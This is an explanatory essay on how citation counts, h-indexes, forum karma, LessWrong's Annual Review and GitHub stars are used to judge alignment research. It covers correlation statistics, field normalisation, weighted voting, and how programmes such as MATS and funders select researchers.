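# Citations, forum karma and other metrics as measures of alignment research quality

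## What the numbers are and who uses them to judge alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. This definition closely follows the wording of *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs (interpretability). Others look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check (scalable oversight), test models for dangerous behaviour, or develop mathematical theory about agents and their goals.

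People who fund, hire or read alignment researchers often lack the time or expertise to assess the work themselves. Many rely on numbers such as how often other papers cite the work, how many votes it received on a forum, or how many programmers have bookmarked the code. Each number is a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of something hard to measure. How good a proxy it is depends on what the person using it wants to judge.

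### The research and its numbers

Alignment researchers publish some of their work as peer-reviewed conference papers. They also post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review or without it. AI companies publish long technical articles on their own websites. Forum posts appear on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. Some of the most widely used products are software and datasets. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says its research fellows have produced a study of how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, a benchmark, and an open-source tool for tracing the steps inside a language model.

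The boundary of the field is partly a matter of opinion. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, the wider field that includes alignment, so it defined the field as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. It then built a classifier that applies this definition to English-language articles in a large academic database. The definition covers robustness, explainability and bias but excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Much of what alignment researchers post on forums is work of this kind, so a count based on such a database will miss it.

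The numbers that come up most often are these:

- A citation count is the number of later works that list a paper among their references.
- A field-normalised citation count is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers of the same field and year. It depends on where someone draws the border of the field, since the border decides which papers go into the average.
- The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The h-frac is the same index after dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors.
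- Karma is the weighted sum of up and down votes on a forum post, or the total a user has earned from such votes.
- The Annual Review is LessWrong's yearly vote on which posts still look valuable at least a year after publication.
- A pingback is a link from one forum post to another, the forum's equivalent of a citation.
- A GitHub star is a bookmark that any user of GitHub, a site for sharing code, can give to a project with one click.

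Most of these metrics cover only some forms of research output. A forum post can have hundreds of points of karma and no entry in a citation index, and a popular piece of software may have thousands of stars and no paper to cite. There is no agreed way to convert one metric into another.

### What a number might stand for

The "quality" of alignment research can mean at least three things. The first is soundness, meaning that the experiment measured what its authors claim, the proof holds and the conclusions follow. The second is usefulness to other researchers, who may build on a method, run the code or argue with the idea. The third is the contribution to making AI safe, which is usually what a philanthropic funder is paying for.

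Research can easily be sound, useful to other researchers, or good for safety without being all three. A careful replication can be sound without changing anyone's work, and a flawed benchmark can be useful for years because everyone needs some benchmark. A technique that hundreds of papers adopt may do more to speed up AI development than to make it safer, while a short memo that persuades one company to fix its monitoring could matter a great deal and never be cited. Citations, pingbacks and stars record use, so on their face they bear most directly on usefulness, and treating them as evidence of soundness or safety requires a further argument.

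People can check whether alignment research is sound and useful, but they usually can't check how much it contributes to safety, at least not yet. Much of it is for systems more capable and autonomous than those its authors can test, and UK AISI warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for later ones. Even after such systems arrive, success would mostly mean that harms did not happen, and nobody can rerun history without a given paper to see what difference it made.

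Work that goes straight into a safeguard is a partial exception. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the protections it uses when deploying its more dangerous models. This kind of use is much closer to a measure of safety than a citation is, but it doesn't show how much harm the protections have prevented.

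Funders know that these metrics are imperfect proxies. The Long-Term Future Fund supported many individual alignment researchers before its managers announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF* (2026). According to a description of the fund for donors in the grants directory Granted AI, organisations must rely on proxies, such as whether their researchers are making progress on relevant questions, and "there is no robust way of knowing" whether success on those proxies will improve the long-term future.

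### How to read a correlation coefficient

Since nobody can observe the contribution to safety directly, researchers who want to check a metric usually compare it with something else, such as expert ratings or a later vote. They report the result as a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at -1 one falls whenever the other rises. Three versions are common, and on the same data they can give very different answers. Take five invented papers:

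| Paper | Citations | Expert rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 7 |
| D | 27 | 8 |
| E | 200 | 6 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each paper, we multiply its difference from the average number of citations (50) by its difference from the average rating (6). The products sum to 52. Given how spread out the two columns are, the sum could be at most about 533, and dividing 52 by 533 gives 0.10, which appears to show almost no relationship. The coefficient is this low because paper E is so far from the others in citations that it dominates the calculation, and its rating is exactly average.

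Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so Paper E counts only as first of five in citations and third in rating. The coefficient is 0.7. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of papers. The more cited paper is rated higher in eight of the ten possible pairs and lower in two (C with E, D with E), so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Citations in real fields are distributed much like this column, with a few papers far ahead of the rest, so it is usually safer to use a rank-based coefficient or take the logarithm of the counts. Kendall's coefficient tends to be smaller than Spearman's for the same data, so a Kendall coefficient of 0.3 in one study and a Spearman coefficient of 0.4 in another may describe the same strength of relationship.

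Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality and the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that average quality rises in a straight line with the metric. If someone uses the metric to pick the top 100 of 1,000 papers, about 27 of them will also be among the best 100, compared with about 10 if they picked at random. They will still miss about 73 of the best 100, and about 23 of the papers they pick will be worse than the median paper. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore useful for a first pass through a long list, but it is a poor basis for judging a single paper or person.

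The experts' ratings also contain errors. If a metric correlates at 0.4 with true quality, the ratings correlate at 0.7 with true quality, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, a study should find a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 between the metric and the ratings. If the errors are positively correlated, the study will find a higher correlation. For example, experts may rate a paper higher because they know it is famous, which makes the metric look better than it is.

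### Who publishes the numbers, and who selects by them

Alignment organisations use metrics most openly to describe themselves. MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs newer researchers with mentors, mainly in Berkeley and London, has put citation totals in its recruitment material for several rounds. The totals appear in the calls *Apply to MATS 9.0* and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, in the longer guide *Applying to MATS* from January 2026, and in a mailing-list notice from that June (MATS, 2026). *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists them under the heading "Our track record". The programme's website gives the same totals and adds an h-index for the whole organisation. One MATS recruiting e-mail links the citation count to a Google Scholar profile, so readers can look it up.

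| Announcement | Papers | Citations | Organisational h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for the 9.0 cohort | 115+ (preprints) | 5,200+ | 32 |
| Call for summer 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| January 2026 guide | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 |
| June 2026 notice | 200+ | 12,300+ | – |
| Call for winter 2027 and website | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

Between January 2026 and the winter 2027 call, which closed in September 2026, the number of MATS papers grew by about a third and the number of citations more than doubled. Unless the new papers drew citations far faster than the old ones, most of the added citations went to papers MATS had already counted in January. An organisation's h-index also rises as more people join and publish, so it is a weak basis for comparing organisations of different sizes. Organisations outside alignment also announce their h-index. For example, MCML (2026), a machine learning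 centre run by two Munich universities, celebrated reaching 100 in March.

For its fellowship, Anthropic reports how many participants publish rather than how often they are cited. Of the more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship. For an earlier intake, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows produced papers. The drop may mean little, since the wording differs and the newest fellows have had less time to publish.

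MATS has published unusually detailed evidence of how it selects people, in an unsigned analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026). About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. Language models graded the applications against written rubrics. For the largest track, research skills made up half of the combined score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and mentors then ranked the applicants who got through. In two earlier cohorts, reviewers also scored each applicant's "publication record".

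In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, that score was the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow in those two cohorts went on to publish, which is unsurprising, since it uses past publication to predict future publication. The citation figures in the same analysis mostly reflect how much time fellows had to accumulate citations. Fellows from cohort 5.1 averaged 45.9 citations, while those from 9.0, who had had about six months, averaged 2.2.

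Predicting how mentors would rate fellows during the programme was harder. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available application features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. (With a single predictor, that percentage is the square of Pearson's coefficient, so 26% would correspond to about 0.5.) These figures probably overstate how well the features predict ratings, because they were calculated on the same small samples used to fit the models. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, yet the overview advises keeping the publication-record question as the most consistent signal available.

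MATS reports that scores on a coding test predicted which applicants were admitted but had roughly zero correlation with mentors' later ratings. This is probably partly an artefact, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted, and excluding low scorers shrinks any correlation among those who remain. The same will happen with citations in any study that includes only researchers already selected for being well cited.

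MATS chose its mentors by asking other researchers to rate the applicants, although mentors are established researchers with records that could be counted. Filan and Kidd describe the process for winter 2024–25 in *MATS mentor selection*. Twelve advisors rated 87 applicants from 1 to 10, with a median of four ratings per applicant. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and took some between 5 and 7 to keep a spread of research directions. The account doesn't mention citation metrics, and it mentions reputation only once, when MATS took a late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field.

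Other selectors who describe their methods also put judging the work first. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, sets applicants a research task that takes twelve hours or more. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* gives as one reason that the task finds the best applicants, "not just those who look good on paper". Anthropic tells prospective fellows that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about credentials, and that they don't need published papers. Over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full time, so the policy also has some effect on its hiring.

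Among funders, UK AISI gives the fullest account of how it chooses projects. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It shortlisted 101, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it favours people with "a track record of previous valuable work" but is open to newcomers who show other signs of promise. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also makes grants, explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate them. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it chose from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", a phrase too general to show how the proposals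 were judged.

None of these statements sets a minimum citation count, h-index or karma level, but that doesn't establish that reviewers ignore such metrics. A busy reviewer judging "team capability" or "track record" might glance at a Google Scholar profile. How reviewers assess these criteria is undocumented, as is any use of karma or GitHub stars in deciding on grants or jobs. Even less is known about staff hiring at the AI companies, since Anthropic's statement covers its fellowship but not its permanent posts.

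## The case for citations as evidence of research value

A reviewer who checks an applicant's citations is following a common practice in science. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, report a survey of 3,827 researchers in many fields by the publisher Springer Nature. In the survey, 55% said metrics entirely or mostly determined how others assessed their work, and only 2% said the assessment was purely qualitative. Expert time is short, and Thelwall and Yang mention that some people also distrust expert judgement as subjective. Defenders of citations add that citation counts contain information an expert panel doesn't have.

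### A judgement by people who had a use for the work

A researcher who cites a paper has usually found some use for it. One citation is weak evidence of the paper's value, but a well-known paper has hundreds or thousands. The people who tried a method know whether it worked for them, and a committee of five can't have all of that knowledge.

Bornmann and Marx (2013), in *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists*, compare citation to a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Crowds are this accurate only if people judge independently, which Bornmann and Marx think most citing authors do.

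Citation data is also cheap to collect, because authors write reference lists anyway and databases compile them automatically. By contrast, *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede et al., 2020) mentions an estimate of €250 million for the cost of a UK research assessment that didn't rely on citation data. Citations can also help expose favouritism. An assessor can give a friend's paper a high score but can't make several hundred strangers cite it, so a large gap between the score and the citation count is a reason to ask the assessor for an explanation.

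Bornmann and Marx admit that the comparison with the ox is imperfect. Visitors could guess the ox's weight too low as well as too high, but a researcher who reads a paper and finds it useless doesn't change its citation count. An uncited paper may be bad or just unread. High counts are therefore better evidence of usefulness than low counts are of uselessness.

The independence of citations is also doubtful, because authors copy references from each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Copied citations create renowned papers?*, modelled scientists who each pick three papers at random, cite them, and copy a quarter of those papers' references. The model reproduces the real distribution of citations, including the few papers with enormous counts. The existence of very highly cited papers therefore isn't evidence that those papers are the best. The model doesn't show that scientists cite at random,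 though, since different processes can produce the same distribution.

### Debts and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton saw citation as the repayment of an intellectual debt, because authors build on earlier work and are expected to acknowledge it. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, argue that anyone who evaluates research by citations implicitly relies on this theory. If the theory is right, each citation marks one use of the work, and adding them up makes sense.

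The rival view, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Gilbert, is that authors cite mainly to persuade readers that their claims are credible. Citing a famous paper is more persuasive than citing an obscure one. If Gilbert is right, high citation counts partly measure how much authority a paper lends to those who cite it, and exaggerate its influence on their research. We would then want to sort citations by type before counting them.

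Both motives clearly exist. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) lists reasons for citing that range from paying homage to pioneers to disputing someone's claim to have been first. In the studies Bornmann and Leibel review, up to 50% of citations are perfunctory and up to 40% are meant to persuade.

How much the errors in citation counts matter depends on whether they are noise or bias. Noise is unwanted variation in what different authors choose to cite, and much of it cancels out in a large total. Bias is a tendency that authors share, such as a preference for citing papers with statistically significant results, and more citations don't remove it.

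Teplitskiy and colleagues tested the two theories by asking 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. The authors rated 54% of the 17,154 references as having minor or very minor influence, which fits Gilbert's theory that citations are used to persuade. But references to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence, whereas if persuasion explained the high counts, the unimportant citations should go mostly to famous papers. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000, and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. If those rates held for all of a paper's citations, a paper with 1,000 citations would have had a major influence on about 2,500 times as many papers as one with a single citation, so raw counts would understate the difference.

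This is probably the best evidence for counting citations, but it is evidence about influence, which depends partly on reputation. In the same survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some authors, chosen at random, how often a reference had been cited, then asked them to rate its quality. Seeing the count lowered the ratings of papers in the less cited half. The survey also covered papers published in 2015, so it provides little direct evidence about alignment research.

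### Citing work to criticise it

People do cite papers they think are wrong, which is the most common objection to counting citations, but they don't do it very often. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) describes a classifier trained on 15,000 citations labeled by immunologists. It identified 2.4% of 762,355 citations in an immunology journal as negative. The rate was 1.7% in a small, hand-checked sample of mathematics papers.

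Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched about four million articles for phrases that signal disagreement, such as "no consensus". These phrases appeared in 0.31% of sentences containing citations, and in only 0.06% of such sentences in mathematics and computer science. These figures underestimate disagreement, because the researchers kept only search terms that rarely produced false positives and so missed disagreement that was worded differently.

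The evidence closest to alignment gives a much higher number. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the citations in 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences in 2025. The model labelled 19% as contrasting, 21% as supporting and 60% as neutral. However, "contrasting" includes every baseline that a paper claims to improve on. Machine learning researchers usually choose a baseline because it is well known or works reasonably well, so citing one is often mildly favourable. The rate of real criticism is probably far below 19%.

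Negative citations also tend to go to papers that people take seriously. In the immunology data, about 7% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation, and those papers typically had more citations overall than the rest. So this objection is fairly weak for large citation counts.

Negative citations can make up most of a single paper's total. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 72.7% of 1,153 works citing Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper linking vaccination to autism did so negatively.

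A bigger problem with using citations to judge soundness is that criticism barely reduces them. Catalini and colleagues compared criticised papers with similar uncriticised ones and found only a small drop in citations, eight or more years after the first negative citation. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) likewise found no evidence that papers criticised in letters to journals later received fewer citations than expected. Anyone checking whether a result has held up has to look for the criticism separately.

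AI writing tools may also weaken the argument for citations. If researchers let models pick their references, a citation no longer reflects the judgement of someone who had a use for the work. Liu and colleagues hid the citation sentences in conference papers and asked six language models, including GPT-5.1, to replace them. Depending on the model, 10.7% to 17.2% of the new citations were contrasting, and the papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by humans.

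### Comparing papers from different fields

A paper on a popular topic has more potential citers than one on an obscure topic. Field normalisation tries to correct for this by dividing a paper's citations (*c*) by the average for its field and year (*e*):

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{c}{e}.$$

A score of 1 is average. Here is an invented example with two papers from the same year:

| Paper | Citations (*c*) | Field average (*e*) | Score (*c/e*) |
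|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment paper | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Language-model paper | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The theoretical paper scores higher although it has fewer than a third as many citations. But the ranking reverses if we treat both as machine learning papers and assume that papers in that field average 40 citations. The theoretical paper then scores 0.75 and the language-model paper 2.5.

Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, argue that there is no objective way to decide how broad a field should be. If empirical papers on some topic get more citations than theoretical ones, we can conclude that the empirical papers have more impact, or we can treat the two kinds as separate fields and correct for the difference. If we keep dividing fields like this, we eventually have no papers left to compare with each other.

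Few people work on alignment theory, so even an excellent paper can't get many citations, which is a reason to compare it only with papers in a narrow field. But other researchers may have looked at the theory and decided it wasn't useful to them, and a narrow comparison would hide that. The field's outer border is just as uncertain. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of 6,442 conference papers, found that the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate, though both concern alignment in a broad sense. Anyone comparing citation counts also has to choose whether to treat them as one field or two.

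Citation counts can be normalized without sorting papers into fields. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) describes scores that give a citation less weight if it comes from a journal whose papers have long reference lists. These scores would be hard to apply to alignment preprints and forum posts, which don't belong to a journal.

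We also have to choose how to combine papers. If one person wrote both papers in the table, we can average the two scores and get 2.5, or divide total citations by total expected citations (130/60) and get about 2.2. This choice can determine whether a record is above or below average. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives an example of a set of publications that scores 1.07 by the first method and 0.88 by the second.

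### Maps of the field and AI reviewers

A fairly modest use of citations is to group related papers. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a map of science that groups papers by their citation links. They used keywords about robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods for learning what people want), then read samples of titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant clusters. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

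They called the most cited papers in each area "foundational". One paper, on inputs designed to fool neural networks, had more than 6,000 citations, and they concluded that it had become the standard summary of early work on the problem. This seems a reasonable use of a citation count, since the question was which papers other researchers had relied on.

Some AI researchers have gone further and used citations to train models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat citations as a research community's judgment of a paper. They matched 720,341 pairs of papers by field and date and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. They then used such a model to train a second one that proposes research ideas.

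*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) objects that a high-or-low label doesn't record how large the difference is. It also points out that the paired papers have different research goals, so the model can learn which topics are popular without learning which ideas are good. The paper's own model reads a goal and an idea together and predicts one of five levels of citations per year. It picked the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training.

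Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to peer review in *ReviewGuard*. They first trained a model to imitate reviews of AI papers, then rewarded it for giving ratings that matched later citations. The target rating is the number of citations divided by five, capped at 10. The model also gets a bonus for giving a rating of 7 or higher to a paper that ends up with more than 150 citations.

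They tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The Spearman correlation between its ratings and citations was 0.612. On the 1,000 most cited of these papers it was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers. The second comparison needs some caution:

- Rasool and colleagues selected the 1,000 papers by the outcome that the model was trying to predict.
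- The human figure is hard to square with their own averages. Reviewers gave 5.32 to the most cited tenth of these papers and 5.06 to the least cited tenth, with no steady decline in between.
- Simple models using information such as topic, year, venue and author details reached 0.53, so much of what predicts citations may have little to do with the quality of the research.

The reward also uses raw citations. In the invented example above, the target rating would be 6 for the theoretical paper and 10 for the language-model paper, the reverse of their order under narrow fields. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that using the score to accept or reject papers would give authors an incentive to rewrite titles and abstracts to raise it.

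LessWrong users have discussed using citations just once to check which papers or posts matter most, giving more weight to citations from works that are themselves well cited. People couldn't prepare for the check if they didn't expect it. One commenter replied that it is too late to do this for scientific papers, because researchers have had reasons to chase citations for decades, but that it might work for LessWrong posts, because the people writing them had never cared about being cited.

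Another participant thought that the most cited papers in a subfield tend to be the ones that introduced or greatly improved a key idea. But they had repeatedly seen too few citations go to studies large enough to show whether a widely adopted method works, either because the answer seems obvious afterwards or because people stop working on the method.

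## The case for forum votes as peer review

Citation databases leave out most forum posts, so alignment researchers who publish on forums need another signal of quality. Readers vote on their posts, often within hours. Defenders of forum voting think it serves some of the purposes of peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few experts to check a paper before publishing it.

### Why a forum and not a journal

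Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, who also worked on LessWrong, launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but a forum allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Researchers were already posting on company blogs and a few small sites, but the developers thought none of these worked as a place for discussion among the 50 to 100 people they counted in the field.

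The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, lists immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking as advantages over a journal. It also calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet share basic assumptions and methods. This strengthens the case for having many raters. If experts disagree about what good work looks like, the verdict of two or three referees depends heavily on which experts the editor happened to ask. (Some alignment researchers have since come back to the idea of a journal and are planning one.)

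Forum readers can also downvote a post they find useless, but they can't lower a paper's citation count. Critics can comment directly below a forum post, while critics of a journal article usually have to publish elsewhere, where many people who cite the article won't see the criticism.

But a vote contains much less information than a referee's report. LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a reader may well upvote a post whose conclusion they reject. Voters don't have to give reasons, and nobody is responsible for checking the details, so a post with a long proof can get a high score from people who skipped the proof. Karma seems to measure how interesting and useful readers found a post, and is weaker evidence that the post is sound.

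### How the votes add up

A LessWrong user can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. Either kind can be up or down. The number of points depends on the voter's own karma. These are some of the values in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
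| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

LessWrong lowered the maximum for a normal vote from 3 points to 2 in February 2020, though some old descriptions still give the earlier figure.

Suppose three users, each with 10,000 karma, strongly upvote a post, and 26 newcomers with no karma downvote it. Each strong upvote adds 9 points and each downvote subtracts 1, so the post ends up at +1 although 26 of the 29 voters disliked it. With one point per person, it would be at −23. The newcomers couldn't lower the score by voting strongly, because their strong votes are also worth only one point.

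The result depends as much on whether people cast normal or strong votes as on who they are. If the three established users had cast normal votes, the score would have been 6 − 26 = −20. Nine opponents with only 100 karma each could have cancelled all 27 points with strong votes.

LessWrong has no fixed rule about when to use a strong vote. In a discussion on the site, one user who had checked six weeks of their own votes reported strongly upvoting somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts, but hardly any comments. Another user had started using strong upvotes more often and considered it a bad habit. Two readers who each have 10,000 karma and the same opinion of a post can therefore affect its score differently, with one adding 2 points and the other 9. The site also automatically gives each new post a strong upvote from its author, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9.

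Readers can see how many people voted by hovering over the score. The count is worth checking when using karma to judge a researcher, since a score of 27 means something quite different when it comes from three people than when it comes from twenty.

Votes also affect who sees a post. The list of recent posts on the homepage balances karma against age, so posts with more upvotes stay near the top for longer. The software limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. Moderators decide which posts are eligible for the default homepage list, and each week they pick about three posts to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025. Some of a featured post's karma therefore comes from the moderators' decision to feature it.

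LessWrong bans mass voting and voting from fake accounts, and moderators can reverse a user's past votes. They rarely look at who voted for what. When they do, it is usually only one moderator who looks, after several have agreed that there is a reason to.

In 2022, LessWrong added an agreement score to comments as an experiment, separate from karma. A reader can upvote a well-argued comment and still mark that they think it is wrong. An agreement score would be at least as useful for research posts, but they don't have one, so a post's karma still mixes approval of the topic, the writing and the conclusion.

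### Do weighted votes entrench insiders?

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users who have earned the community's trust than to votes from people who have just signed up. One user recalled that part of the aim was to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. There is a reasonable argument for weighting votes on technical work too. If a post about alignment spreads on social media, many of the people who vote on it will know little about the subject, and an unweighted count would mostly measure how far the post had spread.

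A user called Czynski attacked the system in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed", 2021). Czynski's main worry was social proof, the tendency to believe something because others seem to believe it. Respected users already influence people through what they write. Weighted votes extend that influence to everything those users endorse, and because everyone sees the same scores, readers come to assume that the respected users are right. Czynski proposed fixes ranging from sorting posts by the unweighted number of votes to abolishing votes.

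The replies were mixed. One defender pointed to people such as the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who had joined the site, written excellent posts and shaped its culture. These examples show that newcomers can rise, but they leave out any good writers who got little attention and left. Another user asked for examples of high-quality posts by lesser-known authors with strangely low scores, and Czynski didn't give any. A user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong agreed that the problem was serious and was embarrassed not to have foreseen it, but wasn't sure it outweighed the benefits.

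One commenter pointed out that the disagreement depends on whether people with more karma are better judges. If they are, giving their votes more weight makes the scores more accurate, which could justify some extra conformity. Nobody in the discussion had data on this.

Vote weights are less extreme than the objection suggests. Someone who writes ten posts that earn 100 karma each has a strong vote worth 6 points, while a user with ten times as much karma has one worth 9. A new contributor whose work people like can get most of an insider's voting power fairly quickly.

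I would put more weight on a different problem: people earn karma for quantity as well as quality, and on any subject.

A user with 10,000 karma from essays on other topics can change an interpretability post's score by up to nine points, while a professor of machine learning who joined yesterday can change it by only one.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, has a similar voting system and has drawn similar complaints. *Revisiting the karma system* reports that its writer already had a strong vote worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen full posts there. It also warns of inflation, because users' votes grow as they accumulate karma, so recent posts tend to score higher than equally good older ones. Anyone comparing karma across years would need to adjust for this, much as field normalisation does for citations. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*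 proposes abolishing strong votes or reducing their weight from four times a normal vote to twice.

### The Alignment Forum's smaller electorate

The Alignment Forum deals with part of this problem by keeping its karma separate from LessWrong's. The two sites share accounts and a database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where readers see both scores. Only people with standing on the Alignment Forum can change a post's Alignment Forum score, so karma from essays on other topics doesn't carry over.

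Membership of the Alignment Forum is small and by invitation. The team gave the number of members as 50 to 100 at the launch and again in 2021. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Voting is open to a slightly wider group. At the launch, the developers said that anyone whose work a member had promoted could start earning Alignment Forum karma and voting with it.

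This makes Alignment Forum karma closer to a rating by specialists, but it also reflects what those specialists like to read. Before the launch, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4 and new machine learning research 4.2. Forecasting work with no unusual relevance to alignment averaged 2.2, so a post of that kind may get low karma just because the forum's readers want to see little forecasting there.

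The main complaint about forum membership is that the standards are opaque. An academic who had co-written a review of interpretability research applied three times and got a response only through a personal contact. They found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the forum, and they worried that other researchers would see the field as a closed club.

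One of the forum's administrators replied that almost all the researchers consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because most are so low in quality. The administrator compared members to a journal's editors, since they choose what to promote, and noted that journals don't choose their editors very transparently either. Anyone could still post on LessWrong and get comments immediately. Explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff.

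This is a fairly good defence of having high standards, but a weaker one of leaving them vague. The administrator also said the team had considered the academic for membership and decided against it, and admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. Applicants can't easily challenge a blind spot if they don't know what the standards are.

In August 2021 the forum began accepting direct submissions from non-members. It promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation if it rejects a post, which appears on LessWrong in the meantime. This answers much of the complaint about publishing. But membership still usually requires several existing members to be excited about someone's work, so the people whose votes count most have largely chosen each other.

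Even fewer people decide which posts get promoted. According to the administrator, a few members do almost all of the promoting. One member, who had never promoted anyone else's post, was surprised to hear that promoting posts was part of the role.

### A second vote a year later

Karma mostly records first impressions, but LessWrong also runs an Annual Review, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The posts are up to two years old when they are reviewed, so the initial excitement has passed and people have had time to find flaws.

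*Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced LessWrong's review of 2024 posts, explains why the site needs one. Mathematicians can check proofs and physicists can often repeat experiments, but most of the questions people discuss on LessWrong have no such test. Even when alignment researchers run experiments that others can replicate, it's often unclear how much the results tell us about the risks that motivated the research. One of the more sceptical members of the site's team wrote the announcement, and reported that the team argues every year about whether the review is worth the time.

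The review has three phases:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs at least two positive votes to continue.
2. For about a month, users write reviews. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks, users vote again, after at least skimming the reviews.

Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45, which follows the formula

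$$\text{cost of a vote of strength } n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Unlike in ordinary karma voting, each voter has a limited budget, enough for eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4. Stronger votes use disproportionately more of the budget, so voters have a reason to save them for the posts they care about most.

The review corrects for hasty voting but still gives more weight to users with more karma. LessWrong multiplies each review vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so a 4 from someone with 10,000 karma counts for 36, while a 9 from someone with 100 karma counts for 27. Another user objected that only very active readers know enough posts to spend all 500 points, which gives them even more influence. However, LessWrong publishes separate results for users with at least 1,000 karma and for all users, so readers can check how much established users change the outcome.

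The results for 2024 posts came out in February 2026. The figures for the previous year are from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

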